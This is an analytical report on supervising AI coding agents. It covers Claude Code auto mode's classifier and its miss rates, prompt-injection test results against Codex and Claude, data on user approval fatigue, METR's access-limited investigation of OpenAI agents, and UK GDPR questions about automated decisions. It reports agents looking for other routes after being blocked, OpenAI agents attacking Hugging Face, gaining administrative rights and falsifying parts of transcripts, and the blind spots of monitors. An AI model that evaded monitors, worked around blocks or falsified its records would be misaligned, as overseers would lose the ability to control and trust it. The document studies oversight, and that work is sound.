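4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

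In breast screening, a high score sends the mammogram to a second radiologist, but when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the action normally goes back to the agent. The user is "on the loop", supervising the agent, rather than "in the loop", approving actions before they run. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action afterwards, but Claude Code only returns to asking for permission after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

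According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. But if the agent tries to cancel "job 123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

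The article describes two stages. The first is a quick check meant to err towards blocking, and it wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees. A slower check then re-examined the blocked actions, which cut that figure to 0.4%. But the second check also released some dangerous actions. In a test on 52 real cases, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

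That 17% is only nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher than the test suggests, because the test included only actions that an employee had refused at the time or that somebody had flagged later, and so left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

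Users can set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to upload anything before they have reviewed it. The classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads. But it rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost if the software condenses a long session. Anthropic advises users who want a guarantee to write a rule.

The supplier can also change what the classifier allows. The engineering article's list of actions to block included uploading code directly to a project's main branch, the shared version that others build on. The current documentation allows this by default, subject to other checks on the upload's contents. The change may be reasonable, since a team can still require a prompt and the repository may have its own protections. But a team that relied on the old default would now have less review without having changed any settings.

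Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts to mislead each model by hiding malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time in the Full Access mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 5.83% of the time in its Auto-review mode. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models even without the permission checks.

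Auto-review therefore appears to have stopped many of the attacks on Codex, but most of the gap between the two products came from the models. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so these figures may be out of date.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code when Manual mode was still the default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

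Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

The agent also stops to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

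The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in simple ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Claude classified the actions, and in checks it sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper limits. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

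Anthropic chose what to measure and which comparisons to publish, and outsiders can't recalculate the results from the underlying sessions. It also sells the product, and agents that run longer without a person can do more paid work. The figures may still be accurate, and several that Anthropic publishes are unflattering. The study also can't show how people supervise other companies' agents.

The comparison by experience also can't establish that experience made users more willing to approve actions automatically. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. These unusually heavy users may have trusted agents from the start.

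### Trust or fatigue

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to the engineering article, and 97% according to the August announcement. Neither explains how Anthropic drew its sample, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the approval rate has risen.

A high approval rate may be justified, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Someone who has watched an agent run the same test 50 times has good reason to approve it again. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems important. The higher interruption rate among experienced users also suggests that they are still watching.

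Interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also have longer turns, which would give them more time to interrupt in each one. An interruption also can't prevent harm the agent has already done, such as deleting the wrong database.

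Anthropic suspects fatigue, but an approval rate, like an override rate, can't show whether reviewers are careful. The company therefore commissioned an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The table, calculated from Anthropic's published totals, compares their answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

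| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the fatigue explanation well.

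The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. A programmer whose own database was at stake would presumably check commands more carefully. The announcement also doesn't include the number of safe commands the testers refused, which is needed to judge their performance fully. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is unlikely to disappear altogether in real work.

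A second comparison, which uses real sessions, is less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The order could be reversed as a share of all sessions if the systems flagged auto sessions more often. For example, if they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, about six flagged manual sessions and seven flagged auto sessions would contain such an action. The announcement doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

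Anthropic concludes from its February study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The experiment supports that view for routine commands, but it doesn't show that an automated reviewer is good enough for rare, serious ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An employer could require approval prompts only for such actions, which would also reduce the number of prompts its staff might tire of.

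### What METR received from OpenAI

Users and employers can see what their own agents do, but an outsider who investigates a supplier's agents depends on the supplier for the records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the access they had.

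The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI selected these records, though METR influenced the selection by asking for more. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR then drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

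In mid-August, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR sampled another 100 messages and this time linked 99 of them to agents in its collection.

METR had in effect randomly audited OpenAI's selection. It could find out how much was missing only because it had a second list to sample from, since even a careful reading of the first 285 transcripts would not have shown this. The second list also came from OpenAI and covered only one of the places where the agents communicated, although OpenAI estimated that it held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. One miss in 100 is also compatible with nearly 5% of the board's messages coming from agents outside the collection.

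The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigators were also not certain that every record was genuine, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, and the investigators could cover so much material in six days only by having AI agents read most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators overlooked for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues checked some of the work by hand but say they had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

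### The terms of access

OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. METR had argued that independent investigations should also cover root causes and planned countermeasures, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The public can therefore learn much more from the August report about what happened than about whether it could happen again.

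OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they learn more from the statement than they would from unexplained omissions.

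METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on future invitations face this problem even when the company is cooperative, as METR found OpenAI to be.

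In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require such access after serious incidents.

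METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent, and OpenAI provided more than it first planned. But the company could have stopped after the first visit. The public would then have had a report based on a minority of the agents' activity, and METR would not yet have done the check that revealed this. If METR had a legal right to the records, its access would not have depended on OpenAI choosing to invite it back twice.

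In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators, and a White House accord with AI companies provided for an external auditor. An evaluator already inside the company could secure evidence sooner. METR arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrative rights that might have let them alter the board, though METR thinks that unlikely.

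METR's staff worked on site at OpenAI and still had to request each dataset, so working on site does not by itself give an evaluator control over the records. An embedded evaluator or auditor would need the right to draw its own random samples and the right to publish the results without the company's approval, with narrow exceptions for secrets.

### When an agent's action is a decision about a person

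The UK data protection regulator's October 2026 call for evidence on agents could help settle whether approving an agent's action counts as meaningful human involvement.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to sort 200 job applications and turn down the weakest. The agent writes 150 rejections and requests permission to send them, which the recruiter gives with one click. The software records one approved action, but that click settles 150 decisions about people whose applications the recruiter may never have opened. Those decisions would probably still count as solely automated under Article 22A of the UK GDPR.

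Requiring approval for each email would produce 150 prompts, and the recruiter might well approve them as quickly as programmers approve commands. Requiring the recruiter to read each candidate's answers before seeing the agent's proposal would probably help more.
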